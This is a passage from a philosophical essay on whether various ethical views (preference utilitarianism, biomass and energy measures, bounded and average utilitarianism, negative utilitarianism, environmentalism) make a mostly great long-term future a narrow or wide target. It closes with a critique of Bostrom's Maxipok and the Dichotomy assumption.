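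She could refuse to count desires that somebody planted, or count only the desires a being would keep after careful reflection. This might rule out the mind that wishes for a dark sky, but it also makes the view less accepting of different kinds of beings. Differences in resource needs would remain a problem too, because some beings whose desires still count will take far fewer resources to create and satisfy than others.

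A more promising reply is that simple minds have weaker preferences, or fewer of them. How much this helps depends on how to compare desires between minds, which is unsettled. Suppose the energy of one star can run either ten billion minds as complex as ours or ten trillion simple ones, each using a thousandth as much computation, and that every mind gets everything it wants. The table gives the value of each use relative to the better one.

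| How much a satisfied mind counts | Ten billion complex minds | Ten trillion simple minds |
|---|---|---|
| Equally, whatever its size | 0.001 | 1 |
| In proportion to its computation | 1 | 1 |
| In proportion to the square of its computation | 1 | 0.001 |

Only the middle rule makes both uses good. It is somewhat plausible, because a mind that does a thousand times as much thinking may have about a thousand times as many desires. But a mind's weight has to be nearly proportional to its computation. Suppose weight grows with computation raised to some power. For minds that differ in size by a factor of a thousand, the two uses are within a factor of two of each other in value only if that power is between about 0.9 and 1.1. For a factor of a million, it must be between about 0.95 and 1.05.

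So we can't assume that ordinary minds are wasteful, because we don't know how to weigh their desires against those of simpler minds. But not knowing this doesn't support the claim that most uses are about equally good. Someone who thought every power from 0 to 2 was equally likely would give only a 10% probability to the narrow band that makes both uses good. The middle rule also doesn't make all differences in efficiency irrelevant. If one civilisation's computers use ten times as much energy as another's to do the same thinking, it still gets only a tenth as many satisfied minds from the same energy.

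### Life by the kilogram

*Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (Mautner, 2009) distinguishes biotic ethics, which values the basic patterns of life based on genes and proteins, from panbiotic ethics, which holds that we should always seek to expand life. Mautner argues that because humans belong to life, our purpose is to safeguard and propagate it. Expansion into space would advance that purpose. His view doesn't depend on comparing minds.

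This can be turned into a linear view because Mautner (2005), in *Life in the Cosmological Future*, also gives a way to measure life, which is to multiply the mass of living matter by how long it exists. A 1 kg animal or plant contributes 1 kg-year in a year, and a 50 kg human who lives for a century contributes 5,000 kg-years. As a measure of value, this is about as accepting as one could imagine. A five-tonne tree contributes as much in a year as the human does in a lifetime, and so does 50 kg of algae kept alive for a century.

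Mautner says that the total amount of life depends on the available materials and energy, what living matter requires, how fast materials are used up or wasted, and how long the habitat lasts. In *Astroecology and the future of life* (2014), he reports from experiments that meteorites of a type similar to many asteroids can support bacteria, algae, plant cultures and shrimp hatchlings, with fertility comparable to that of agricultural soils. He uses the nutrient content of such meteorites to estimate how much life people could create in this solar system and others like it.

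Biomass has one advantage over satisfied preferences, because a kilogram of living matter requires at least a kilogram of material, while designers might keep finding smaller minds that are easier to please. However, several of the factors that Mautner lists can create large gaps between uses.

Wood is mostly carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, while microbes are rich in nitrogen and phosphorus. If phosphorus is the scarce ingredient, and a kilogram of microbes needs ten times as much of it as a kilogram of forest, then the same asteroid could support ten times as much forest by mass. For someone who values living things by the kilogram, a universe filled with microbes would lose 90% of the achievable value. For someone who counts organisms instead, forests would be almost worthless compared with microbes, because a typical bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and one large tree has the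 mass of billions of billions of them. Microbes and forests both have value on either measure, but they aren't equally good uses of the same asteroid.

Waste may matter even more. Suppose a habitat lasts for T years and steadily loses a fraction w of its living material each year, with no way to recover it. Compared with a habitat that loses nothing, it achieves

(1 − e^(−wT)) ÷ wT

of the possible kg-years. This is above a half only if wT is below about 1.6. For a habitat that lasts ten billion years, the loss must therefore stay below about 1.6 parts in ten billion per year. A biosphere that loses just one part in a million each year would seem almost perfectly sealed to anyone living in it, but would achieve only a ten-thousandth of what was possible. (If energy rather than material set the limit, this kind of waste would matter less.)

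Very inactive forms of life also score well on this measure. Frozen spores need hardly any energy, so if they count as living matter, an enormous cold store of them could produce more kg-years per unit of energy than any forest. Mautner's interest in propagating life suggests that he doesn't have a store of spores in mind. But to exclude it, one has to add a requirement, such as growth or reproduction, and then ask which organisms meet that requirement using the least energy.

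Sending hardy microbes to other planetary systems would be a cheap way to spread life widely. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, expects small nations and even wealthy individuals to be able to afford this very soon. One enthusiast could then start life in many places, but even if it reached most of the stars, the result would probably fall far short of the maximum on a life-centred view. The microbes would probably form a thin layer on or near the surface of each planet, as life does on Earth, and leave nearly all of the planet's material lifeless. To come close to the maximum, a civilisation would have to take planets and asteroids apart and turn them into habitats.

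A pure biomass count is hard to accept as an ethical view because it implies that replacing a person with an equal weight of algae makes no difference if the algae last as long. Mautner asks whether we should expand all life or only intelligent life, which suggests that quantity may not be all that matters. It is also not obvious that more life is always better. Sandberg and the ethicist Asher Soryl conclude that seeding other worlds raises ethical dilemmas so serious that we should wait.

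*Greening the Universe*, a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, offers a richer version. Its tentative objective is to fill the universe with flourishing ecological communities, inspired by Earth's ecosystems but free to evolve in new directions. This avoids treating a vat of algae as an ideal, and it allows for great variety, since what flourishes around a red dwarf may look nothing like a rainforest. But which uses are efficient depends on how we add up flourishing ecosystems. If each ecosystem counts equally, whatever its size, small ones are the best use of material. If ecosystems count by mass, the view has the same problems as valuing biomass. And if a new ecosystem adds more when it differs from those that already exist, the view is no longer separable, although it may still favour expansion.

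### Growth and energy

Since the trouble comes from differences in how many resources things require, one might look for a view that counts the resources themselves. One such view values the total energy that civilisation uses, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. Every use of a joule is then equally good, whether it runs a hospital, a casino or a swarm of self-copying machines.

A view is a candidate here only if it holds that growth is good in itself. Many people will think of effective accelerationism, a movement that favours faster technological progress, but someone can value growth only as a means to curing diseases and making people richer. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a work of philosophical cosmology, comes closer. On its account, the meaning of life is "to replicate at the grandest scale", by means of a close connection between intelligence and the universe. The immortality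 it recommends is cosmological, and it holds that people who embrace it should be ready to die as individuals. It is less clear that its value is linear, because if the aim is for intelligence to help the cosmos reproduce, one success might achieve most of what matters.

Counting energy makes the view linear by definition, but the view has to count only energy that a civilisation uses. Stars release energy whether or not anybody is there, and if that counted, human extinction would lose almost no value and a civilisation could add little. Even when only used energy counts, the same matter can yield very different amounts. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass as energy, while matter that spirals into a rapidly spinning black hole can release up to about 40%. If a civilisation could capture that energy, one that lived on starlight alone would get less than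 a fiftieth of what its matter could provide, so its future would not be mostly great on the energy view.

Other measures of growth, such as intelligence, knowledge or economic output, are even more vulnerable, because better technology may produce a thousand times as much of them from each joule. A growth view is indifferent to how resources are used only to the extent that using them is itself the goal.

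This is also why the energy view is hard to believe. It implies that a civilisation that used a galaxy's output to heat empty rooms would be as good as one that used the same energy to support trillions of happy lives. It also implies that a civilisation that found a way to give everyone the same life with half the energy would have made things worse, unless it used the saved energy for something else. Most people who admire growth admire what it makes possible, and would see these cases as failures of the energy view.

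### Heirs who must be worthy

Some people welcome some non-human successors but not others. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view with its opposite. On the first view, a great future must be recognisably human in its values. A future run by AI successors might seem empty even if it contained plenty of moral reflection and nothing we would find offensive. On the opposite view, which he illustrates with Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", a great future is bound to be radically different from the present in its values, and perhaps in the kinds of beings living in it.

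The word "worthy" suggests that not just any successor will do. This makes the idea more plausible than a pure growth view, because an automated PepsiCo wouldn't qualify merely by being large. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) sets similar conditions, arguing that we should leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect philosophically and change their values as a result, but only once they are aligned, coherent and well tested.

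Such conditions can be treated as a threshold, so that all futures controlled by worthy successors are about equally good. Someone who believes this has something like the flat view, and should explain why it doesn't matter if one worthy successor creates a million times as many wonderful lives as another from the same resources. Alternatively, we can trust a worthy successor to find out what is best and do it. This may be a good strategy, but it makes us more likely to hit the target without making the target any wider.

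### Efficiency that nobody pursues for moral reasons

Future agents have their own reasons to want efficient computers, and presumably also careful recycling and plenty of energy. This helps the energy view most, because energy is useful for nearly everything. If black holes prove a practical source of power, ambitious civilisations will have their own reasons to use them, and may close the gap between starlight and the best source without holding the energy view. The biomass view benefits less, because people can recycle carefully and still prefer machines to forests.

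Preference utilitarians face a difficulty because agents try to produce what they want efficiently, and what they want usually isn't the largest possible number of satisfied preferences. An AI that wants paperclips will try to make them with as few resources as possible, and each mind it can do without frees more resources for paperclips. Barnett says something similar about the aligned case, where he expects the cost of producing goods and services to determine whether AI workers are conscious. If unconscious workers are slightly cheaper, efficiency will reduce the number of beings who have any satisfaction at all.

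Competition might lead to a better outcome. If AIs copy themselves, and those that need the fewest resources spread fastest, a universe could fill with small, efficient minds even though nobody chose this for moral reasons. Barnett suggests that AIs may care more about reproduction than humans do. Rohin thinks they would more likely care less, because most humans have at least one child. Even if these minds multiply, they may not be satisfied. A being that always wants more may work harder and spread faster than a contented one, and a total preference utilitarian would count its frustrated desires against the outcome.

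### Which candidates are left

The energy view comes closest to valuing resources linearly with little regard for how they are used, but it is the least plausible as ethics. The biomass view partly succeeds. It can treat many ecosystems as nearly equal if they need similar nutrients and hardly ever lose material, but only by ignoring nearly everything that makes one form of life seem more valuable than another. Total preference utilitarianism is much more plausible than either, and people do hold it. It accepts almost any desire, but it makes a good future a wide target only if larger minds count for more in almost exact proportion to the resources they use, and if likely civilisations put most of their resources into satisfied minds.

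This pattern arises because the resources needed per unit of value can't vary much if the unit is the resource itself, or something close to it, but few people think using resources is good apart from what comes of it. They care about happiness, satisfied desires, knowledge or living communities, and a civilisation can usually get far more of these from the same star by using it differently.

Someone might try to avoid a narrow target with a linear view that counts places. Each star with a free and happy society around it would add one unit of value, however many people live there. This is far more humane than counting joules. But if a thousand separate societies could share one star and flourish equally well, it seems arbitrary to say that they are together worth no more than one. If we count societies instead, a single society that uses a whole star achieves only a thousandth of the possible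 value.

So it is coherent to want more resources without limit and to accept most of their likely uses as nearly the best. But among views that people hold for recognisable moral reasons, it is hard to find one that clearly does both. A total utilitarian may sincerely say that she isn't fussy about how people live, and still be committed to thinking that nearly all the ways they are likely to live fall far short of the best.

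## Impartial views that seem content with limited resources, and why some still demand precision

Even a total utilitarian who accepts many ways of living thinks that a great future must use most of the reachable universe. People who find this absurd may prefer a view on which much less seems to be enough. They might hold that value has a low ceiling, or that how well people live on average matters, not how many people there are. A low ceiling made the target wide in the earlier examples, where one perfect star system was worth half as much as the best feasible future. But those examples left out any value beyond humanity's reach, and mostly left out harm.

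### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

An impartial view has no obvious reason to apply its ceiling to humanity alone, so suppose it applies to everything. Let T be the amount of good in the whole universe, measured in perfect star systems, and let the value of the universe be

T ÷ (T + 1).

This curve rises steeply at first and then levels off toward 1. If humanity is alone, one perfect star system brings the value halfway to 1. But suppose other civilisations have already filled a hundred times as many stars as humanity could ever reach, so that T starts at 10²⁴. The curve is almost flat there, and the short stretch that humanity can affect is almost a straight line. If humanity fills half of the reachable stars, it achieves about 0.502 of the best feasible value, and if it fills only one, about 10⁻²². These scores are nearly the same as on a linear view.

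Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a ceiling on the total value of the universe doesn't make a good future easy to reach. The universe may be vastly larger than the part we can observe, or even infinite, so it very likely contains a huge number of other civilisations. Humanity's contribution is then a tiny share of the total, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so value rises almost linearly with what humanity adds.

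But how small is small enough depends on the curve. On the curve 1 − 2^(−T), each further star system halves the remaining distance to the ceiling, wherever one starts. If others have already created an amount B, and humanity adds x, the gain is

2^(−B) × (1 − 2^(−x)).

The first factor is tiny, but it multiplies every human future equally, so it cancels out when we set the best feasible future at 1. One perfect star system still scores 0.5, however full the universe is. The tanh curve from *Beyond Existential Risk* behaves the same way once the total is large. The argument therefore works for curves that flatten gradually, like the first one, but fails for curves that flatten exponentially.

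The near-linear result also requires near-certainty that the others exist. On the first curve, the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is almost 1 if we are alone, but only about 10⁻²⁶ in the crowded universe. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that we are alone should therefore rank gambles almost exactly as if we were alone, because that case accounts for nearly all of the expected difference in value.

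### Average utilitarianism in a large population

Average utilitarianism identifies the value of a world with the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it. This seems to remove any reason to want a vast population. But Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that it doesn't if enough beings exist whatever we do. Suppose there are N such beings with average wellbeing c, and humanity adds n people with average wellbeing w. The overall average then changes by

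n × (w − c) ÷ (N + n).

If n is much larger than N, this is close to w − c, and the number of future people hardly matters. If N is much larger than n, it is close to n × (w − c) ÷ N, so twice as many future people make twice the difference. In that case average utilitarianism agrees with critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up the amounts by which people's wellbeing exceeds a fixed level, here c, the average wellbeing of the beings already there. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same result for variable-value views, on which extra people add less and less value.

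They illustrate it by asking how much wellbeing the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They assume that the risk is 50%, that 10¹⁰ people are alive now with an average wellbeing of 1, and that 10¹⁷ future people with an average wellbeing of 2 will exist if there is no catastrophe. They also assume that the background population has an average wellbeing of 0.

| Background population | Average present wellbeing worth giving up for a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk |
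|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 |

The last figure is almost exactly what critical-level utilitarianism implies. A background of 10²⁰ is a little below their conservative estimate of how many vertebrates have lived on Earth, and 10¹³ is roughly the figure they get by counting only mammals and weighting them by lifespan and brain size.

Enough animals have already lived to make average utilitarianism nearly linear about a future confined to Earth, but not about one spread across the galaxies. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that an interstellar civilisation could support 10⁵² lives. Only other civilisations could provide a larger background population. The universe appears to be at least a hundred times as large as the part we can reach, so if life is common, nearly all of it is beyond our influence. But Tarsney and Thomas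 call the existence of such civilisations "entirely speculative".

Average utilitarianism can be linear even without a large background. A thought experiment from the 2025 symposium on existential choices imagines Mr Utility Monster, whose wellbeing grows in proportion to the resources he gets. If he receives everything, the average is just total wellbeing divided by the number of beings who have ever lived, and that number stays the same however much he consumes. (If no being's wellbeing could pass some limit, the average would have a limit too, and a future population much larger than the background would gain almost nothing by growing further.)

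Both results show only that average utilitarianism gives great weight to having more resources. They don't settle whether it also requires using those resources in a very specific way, and the two cases can give opposite answers. Suppose that 10²⁰ beings have lived so far, with an average wellbeing of 0. Future people get exactly as much total wellbeing from the reachable universe as Mr Utility Monster would, but they share it among 10³³ people. The overall average is then about ten trillion times lower than if he had received it all, so on this view almost any society of separate people loses nearly all the achievable value. But if the background population were 10⁴⁰ instead of 10²⁰, the two futures would be about equally good, because neither would noticeably change the number of beings over which we average.

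In a crowded universe, how fussy a view is about the use of resources depends partly on the average wellbeing of everyone else. Suppose a life with wellbeing 6 and a life with wellbeing 10 take the same resources. If the background average is 0, the first is 60% as good a use as the second. If the average is 5, each life counts only for the wellbeing it has above 5, so the lives count for 1 and 5 and the ratio falls to 20%. Humanity's descendants would then make the universe worse by existing if their average wellbeing were 4, even if they were glad to be alive. Tarsney and Thomas think the background average is probably close to zero if the background population is mainly small animals, but could be almost anything if it is mainly advanced civilisations.

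One could avoid all this by counting only the beings in our causal future, which excludes past animals and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas object that we have reason to make the world better, not just the part ahead of us. They also show that people who follow this rule can work against each other. For example, suppose two average utilitarians choose one after the other, each counting only people who live after their own choice. The first must create either a person with wellbeing 0, who will die before the second choice, or a person with wellbeing −1, who will live after it. The second will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

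If the miserable person exists, the second chooser prefers to add the three people, because they raise the average to 3.5, while the single person would raise it only to 2.5. If the miserable person doesn't exist, the second chooser prefers the single person. The first chooser therefore creates the miserable person to get an average of 3.5 instead of 3. Yet both choosers would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

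### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Another way to keep a low ceiling on value is to apply it only to humanity's own contribution. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On a difference-making view, what matters is what we do inside our bubble, however many others there are. This stops value from being almost linear in resources. But the view also needs a rule for how good and bad things combine, and the width of the target depends heavily on that rule.

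Let g be the amount of good in humanity's future and b the amount of bad. We can measure both in star systems, so that one unit of bad is as bad as a perfect star system is good. One rule applies the ceiling to each amount separately:

v = f(g) − f(b).

The other subtracts first and then applies the ceiling to the net amount, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call joint aggregation:

v = f(g − b).

Let f(x) = 1 − 2^(−x) for x ≥ 0, and let f(−x) = −f(x). The two rules agree about futures with no bads but disagree sharply about others.

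| Future | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| One good star system | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² star systems, all good | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 10²² star systems, one of them bad | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 10²² star systems, ten of them bad | 0.001 | almost 1 |
| 10²² star systems, 1% of them bad | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| 10²² star systems, 51% of them bad | almost 0 | almost −1 |

On the separate rule, one bad star system among 10²² is enough to bring the future down to the threshold for being mostly great. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, as in MacAskill's illustration, and the curve for bads is just as steep, the score falls to 0.2. One part in 10²² of the world's present wealth, which is about $400 trillion, is four millionths of a cent.

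If each person in this civilisation lived for a century and spent a third of a trillionth of a second in a state as bad as the rest of their life was good, those moments would add up to as much bad as one bad star system. This assumes that the view counts every bad moment separately. If it first works out how good each life is as a whole, only lives that are bad overall count against the future, and brief pains within happy lives do not. If it nets goods against bads within each star system, 10²² star systems could each contain 1% misery and the future would still score almost 1. The separate rule is therefore much less strict if the view does most of its subtracting before it applies the ceiling.

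The best feasible future may contain some bads too, and this lowers the standard for the others. For a very large civilisation, f(g) is almost 1, so the separate rule gives a raw value of about 2^(−b). If the best feasible future contains b* units of bad, the value of any other large future on our usual scale is

2^(−b) ÷ 2^(−b*) = 2^(−(b − b*)).

This is above a half only if b exceeds b* by less than one. A mostly-great future can therefore contain more bad than the luckiest one in ten thousand, but the difference must be worth less than a single star system. If the amount of bad varies much more than that between futures, a mostly-great future is a narrow target.

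### What the result assumes about bads

The scores would be low even if there were no limit to how bad things could get. If we replace f(b) with 0.5 × b, which has no limit, one bad star system still lowers the score to 0.5, two lower it to 0, and a million lower it to about −500,000. The scores are low because the first bad star system takes away as much value as the first good one adds, while good star systems after the first few add almost nothing to offset this.

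We could make the view more forgiving by letting the curve for bads rise more slowly. Suppose it takes a million bad star systems to get halfway to the limit on disvalue. A civilisation with 10²² stars can then contain almost a million bad ones and still be mostly great, though that is only one in 10¹⁶. But the view now gives almost no weight to suffering on any scale we are familiar with. A society with one flourishing star system and another full of misery would score almost exactly 0.5, which is what it would score without the miserable one.

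We could instead cap the disvalue of bads at a lower level. If it levelled off at 0.4, a universe with 1% of its stars flourishing and 99% in torment would score 0.6 and be mostly great. MacAskill calls such views "entirely implausible". Repeatedly adding the same mixture of many bads and a few goods to an empty world would at first make it worse, but would make it better once the disvalue neared its limit.

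Moorhouse and MacAskill reject any meaningful limit on disvalue under either rule. On the separate rule with equal limits, a world with fifty bad star systems and nothing good is already almost as bad as possible, so adding one good star system and 10²¹ more bad ones would count as a great improvement. The joint rule has a similar problem, because in the same world it would favour a gamble with an even chance of adding either fifty good star systems or 10²¹ more bad ones.

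If the disvalue of bads has no limit, the separate rule avoids that problem, but it makes the target even narrower for anyone who thinks the worst futures are far worse than the best are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view. Someone who holds it needs only a star system or two to supply enough good things, but also needs the future to contain almost no bads.

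### The case against the joint rule

The joint rule does make the target wide. If good and bad star systems count equally, a large civilisation is mostly great as long as the good ones even slightly outnumber the bad. The requirement becomes stricter if bads have more weight. MacAskill estimates, in draft work on moral uncertainty, that bads like suffering should have roughly four to ten times the weight of goods like happiness. If we apply these weights to star systems, a large civilisation can be mostly great with up to about 20% of its star systems bad if the weight is four, and about 9% if it is ten.

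But the value of a large future then depends on a tiny difference. Suppose a million galaxies of bads exactly balance several million galaxies of goods. On the joint rule, this future is as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale tipping" and find it strange that such a small change could matter so much.

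A defender could reply that the added utopia is worth exactly as much as it would be in an otherwise empty universe. Anyone who thinks that a single utopia is more than half as good as the best possible future, and that goods can cancel bads, should expect this result. The problem also has little effect on the width of the target, because goods and bads will almost never balance to within a few star systems out of 10²². But it is still a reason to doubt the view, because it is hard to believe that a universe with millions of galaxies of suffering could be almost as good as one with none.

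The joint rule can also favour extinction over survival. If disvalue has no limit, and each net bad star system subtracts another 0.5, then a reachable universe full of such systems is worth −5 × 10²¹. A gamble between that future and the best feasible one is then worse than extinction if the chance of the bad outcome is above about two in 10²². On a linear view that weighs goods and bads equally, that chance would have to be above a half. MacAskill notes that the joint rule might still favour our survival if our extinction would leave our part of the universe to aliens who were even more likely to create something terrible.

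A view that favours extinction can still have a wide target. If 99% of the futures in which humanity survives are mostly great and 1% are vast dystopias, the target covers 99% of them, yet someone with this view would prefer humanity to die out.

### Difference-making and stochastic dominance

Both rules face a further objection because they consider only the difference that humanity makes. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show that people who want to do good, but are averse to risk in how much good they do themselves, can prefer a worse prospect for the world as a whole. MacAskill observes that one of the paper's examples works equally well against a ceiling on the difference humanity makes.

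In a version of that example, a coin decides whether a distant civilisation creates 10 units of value or none. Humanity can choose between two policies:

| | Heads: others create 10 | Tails: others create 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total value under the steady policy | 20 | 10 |
| Total value under the uneven policy | 10 | 21 |
| Difference humanity makes, steady | 10 | 10 |
| Difference humanity makes, uneven | 0 | 21 |

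The steady policy gives equal chances of a universe worth 10 and one worth 20. The uneven policy gives equal chances of 10 and 21. The uneven policy is therefore at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, which means it stochastically dominates the steady policy. Anyone who simply wants the universe to be as good as possible should prefer the uneven policy.

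Now suppose that the value of humanity's difference d is 1 − 2^(−d/10). The steady policy is worth 0.5 for certain. The uneven policy is worth nothing half the time and less than 1 otherwise, so its expected value is below 0.5. The steady policy is therefore better on this view, and would be even if the 21 were a trillion.

Greaves and colleagues also show that people with such preferences can defeat their shared aim. Suppose two people can each either save two lives for certain, at a small extra cost, or take an even chance of saving four lives or none. Exactly one of the two gambles would succeed, so if both people gamble, together they save four lives at no extra cost. But if each is averse to risk in the difference they make, both may choose the safe option, in which case they save the same four lives but incur the extra cost twice.

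Greaves and colleagues don't claim that such preferences are always wrong, only that they can't come from pure benevolence. They discuss whether a wish for a more meaningful life might justify them. That wish might justify an individual donor's preferences, but it is less clear how it could justify an impartial ranking of futures, which isn't supposed to treat our own civilisation's achievements differently from anyone else's.

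The exponential curve 1 − 2^(−T), applied to the whole universe, seems to avoid this dilemma. It depends only on the total good, so it respects stochastic dominance, and one perfect star system still scores 0.5 whatever others have done. But it falls exponentially when humanity's contribution is negative. A future that adds n net bad star systems scores 1 − 2^n, so about a one in 10²¹ chance of adding seventy is enough to make extinction better than an otherwise perfect future. One could flatten the curve wherever humanity's contribution falls below zero, but that would make it a difference-making view again.

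### When the best universe is empty or untouched

Strict negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so if there is none for humanity to relieve, an empty universe is already perfect. The most value attainable is then zero however large R is, so the view is not scale-hungry. It is unclear whether the view is fussy about how resources are used, because the best use has a value of zero, and the fraction of that value another use achieves is undefined. The view is lenient in that all uses without suffering are equally good, whether they produce a garden, a library or a desert, but it is strict in that no amount of happiness can make up for a moment of pain.

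We can see what happens near this view by starting from the separate rule with unlimited disvalue and lowering the ceiling on goods. Let a future's raw value be

c × f(g) − 0.5 × b,

where c is the ceiling. If the best feasible future contains a great deal of good and no bads, a large civilisation is mostly great only if b is less than c. With c at 1, it must contain less than one star system's worth of bads, and with c at 0.001, less than a thousandth of that. The target keeps shrinking as c falls. When c reaches zero, we have strict negative utilitarianism, and the scale from extinction to the best feasible future disappears.

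Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe negative utilitarianism as the limit of bounded views with lower and lower ceilings. This isn't quite right for the view they are discussing, which uses the joint rule. Under that rule, goods would still cancel bads until the net amount reached zero, which a strict negative utilitarian would never accept.

The view gives different results if humanity could relieve suffering elsewhere. Suppose that a thousand reachable planets contain equal amounts of animal suffering. Extinction would leave all of it in place, so the best feasible future is now better than extinction and the scale works again. A civilisation that ended the suffering on 600 planets, but caused as much new suffering as 200 of them contained, would score 0.4. Value now rises in proportion to the number of planets helped, until there are none left to help. The view still isn't scale-hungry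 in the strict sense, because the amount of existing suffering limits how much good humanity can do by relieving it. But if the planets were scattered across many galaxies, a mostly-great future would need to reach most of them while doing little harm.

The second hard case is the environmentalist view that most of the accessible cosmos should remain a permanent nature preserve. As with negative utilitarianism, extinction already provides most of what matters. Suppose each untouched star system is worth 1 unit, a settled one loses that value, and a good civilisation adds 11 units whatever its size. If humanity stays in its own solar system, the universe is 10 units better than if humanity dies out. Each further system settled removes 1 unit, so a future is mostly great only if people settle fewer than five others.

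This view is fussy about use, at least if people are likely to settle space. Whether it is scale-hungry depends on whether leaving a star alone counts as using it. If it does, twice as many stars allow about twice as much value, and the view is close to linear with a single best use. If only resources that people take count, one star system is enough. On a milder version, all futures that leave most of the cosmos untouched might be about equally good. A few thousand settlements would then be fine, but everyone would still have to show restraint, since a single group that kept expanding could eventually settle most of the cosmos.

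If other civilisations would settle the same region in our absence, our extinction would no longer protect it. Humanity would have to defend it, and the more of it we defended, the better. The environmentalist would therefore want our descendants to reach billions of galaxies and leave them almost untouched.

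## What each combination implies for divided futures and for priorities

The environmentalist's plan works only if everyone goes along with it. But the groups that settle space may want very different things, and each may use its own part of the reachable universe as it likes. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that groups might hold territory roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins, and that this division could last indefinitely if defence is easier than attack.

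Suppose that humanity uses everything within reach. A group that pursues the best use controls a share p of the resources, and everyone else's uses are on average k times as good as the best. On a linear view, the value of this future is

v = p + (1 − p) × k.

Suppose the first group controls a tenth of the resources, so p = 0.1. On a view that counts only a narrow range of uses as valuable, k is close to 0 and the future is worth about 0.1. If the other groups' uses have a value of 0.8 instead, the future is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. On the bounded view 1 − 2^(−x), the first group's 10²¹ perfect star systems are enough to make the value practically 1, even if the other groups produce nothing of value.

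The bounded result changes if the other groups create bads. If the view applies its ceiling to goods and bads separately, a single star system of suffering is still enough to lower the future's value to 0.5. If it subtracts bads from goods first, bads on 5% of all resources leave the value near 1. But if bads take up 15% and only the first group produces goods, using its tenth of the resources, the bads outweigh the goods and the future is worse than extinction.

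On the fussy linear view, value comes in degrees even though the target is narrow. A future worth 0.1 clearly misses the target, but it still contains as much good as two billion perfect galaxies. Each percentage point of resources the first group gains adds 0.01 × (1 − k), whether its share rises from 10% to 11% or from 50% to 51%. That is about 0.01 if k is close to 0, and 0.002 if k is 0.8.

Looking only at the chance of a mostly-great future can therefore be misleading. An alternative to the divided future is a struggle in which the first group has a 10% chance of taking everything and otherwise gets nothing. If other uses are worthless, both are worth 0.1 on a linear view, even though the struggle has a 10% chance of producing a mostly-great future and the division has none. On the bounded view, the division is worth almost 1 and the struggle only 0.1.

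### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, the rule that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either premature extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously.

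MacAskill and Assadi call the underlying assumption Dichotomy: the difference humanity makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, either close to zero (or low) or very high, and nothing we do can move it outside them. If so, the only way to do much good is to make an outcome in the high cluster more likely.

To show what goes wrong without Dichotomy, they split the benefit of an action into two parts:

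ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if we do. The subscript x stands for the action, and b for a baseline of wasting one's time or money. The first part comes from changing the risk of catastrophe, and the second from changing how good the future is if we avoid catastrophe.

In their example, governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If K_b is 1, the first part is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the world government makes things worse by 0.04, even though governments following Maxipok would form it.

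The example assumes a 5% loss of value. If authoritarian rule instead made every star system 5% less good, the loss would still be 5% on a linear view, but almost zero on a view with a low ceiling. On the low-ceiling view, the world government would be worth forming, provided that its methods of control didn't create suffering that, on that view, nothing can offset.

One argument for Dichotomy appeals to Extremity of the Best, the thesis that the best uses of resources are over a thousand times as good as ordinary ones. A civilisation that pursued the best use would then achieve an enormous amount, and any other would achieve comparatively nothing. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some groups might pursue the best use while others don't, so the future could have anything from 0 to 100% of the possible value. Individuals might also divide their resources between selfish projects, what is good,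 and what they wrongly believe to be good.

I think this reply succeeds against a linear view that counts only a few uses of resources as good. Dichotomy is more plausible on a linear view where many uses score well. If every likely use scores between 0.7 and 1, so does every mixture of them, and dividing resources can't produce a future worth 0.3. If civilisations also either fill the reachable universe or stay near home, futures fall into two clusters. A bounded view with a low ceiling supports Dichotomy too, as long as nobody creates many bads.

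A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, argued that division could support Dichotomy even when groups differ greatly. With a vast number of groups, the differences average out, so most surviving futures are about equally good. For example, if 10,000 equal groups each have an independent 10% chance of pursuing the best use, nearly every surviving future scores between 0.09 and 0.11 on the fussy linear view. The commenter concluded that avoiding extinction before the division would matter most.

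But this conclusion holds only if the average is hard to change as well as easy to predict. Before the groups separate, they may share laws, schools and ways of settling arguments. If changing these raised each group's chance from 10% to 20%, nearly every surviving future would score about 0.2, and the change would be as valuable as doubling the probability of survival.

Dichotomy also fits badly with a narrow target. If fewer than 1% of surviving futures are mostly great without special effort, hardly any are clustered near the best. If the rest are nearly worthless, almost every way of surviving counts as an existential catastrophe, and Maxipok requires much more than survival. If the rest are instead spread across the middle of the range, Dichotomy is false.

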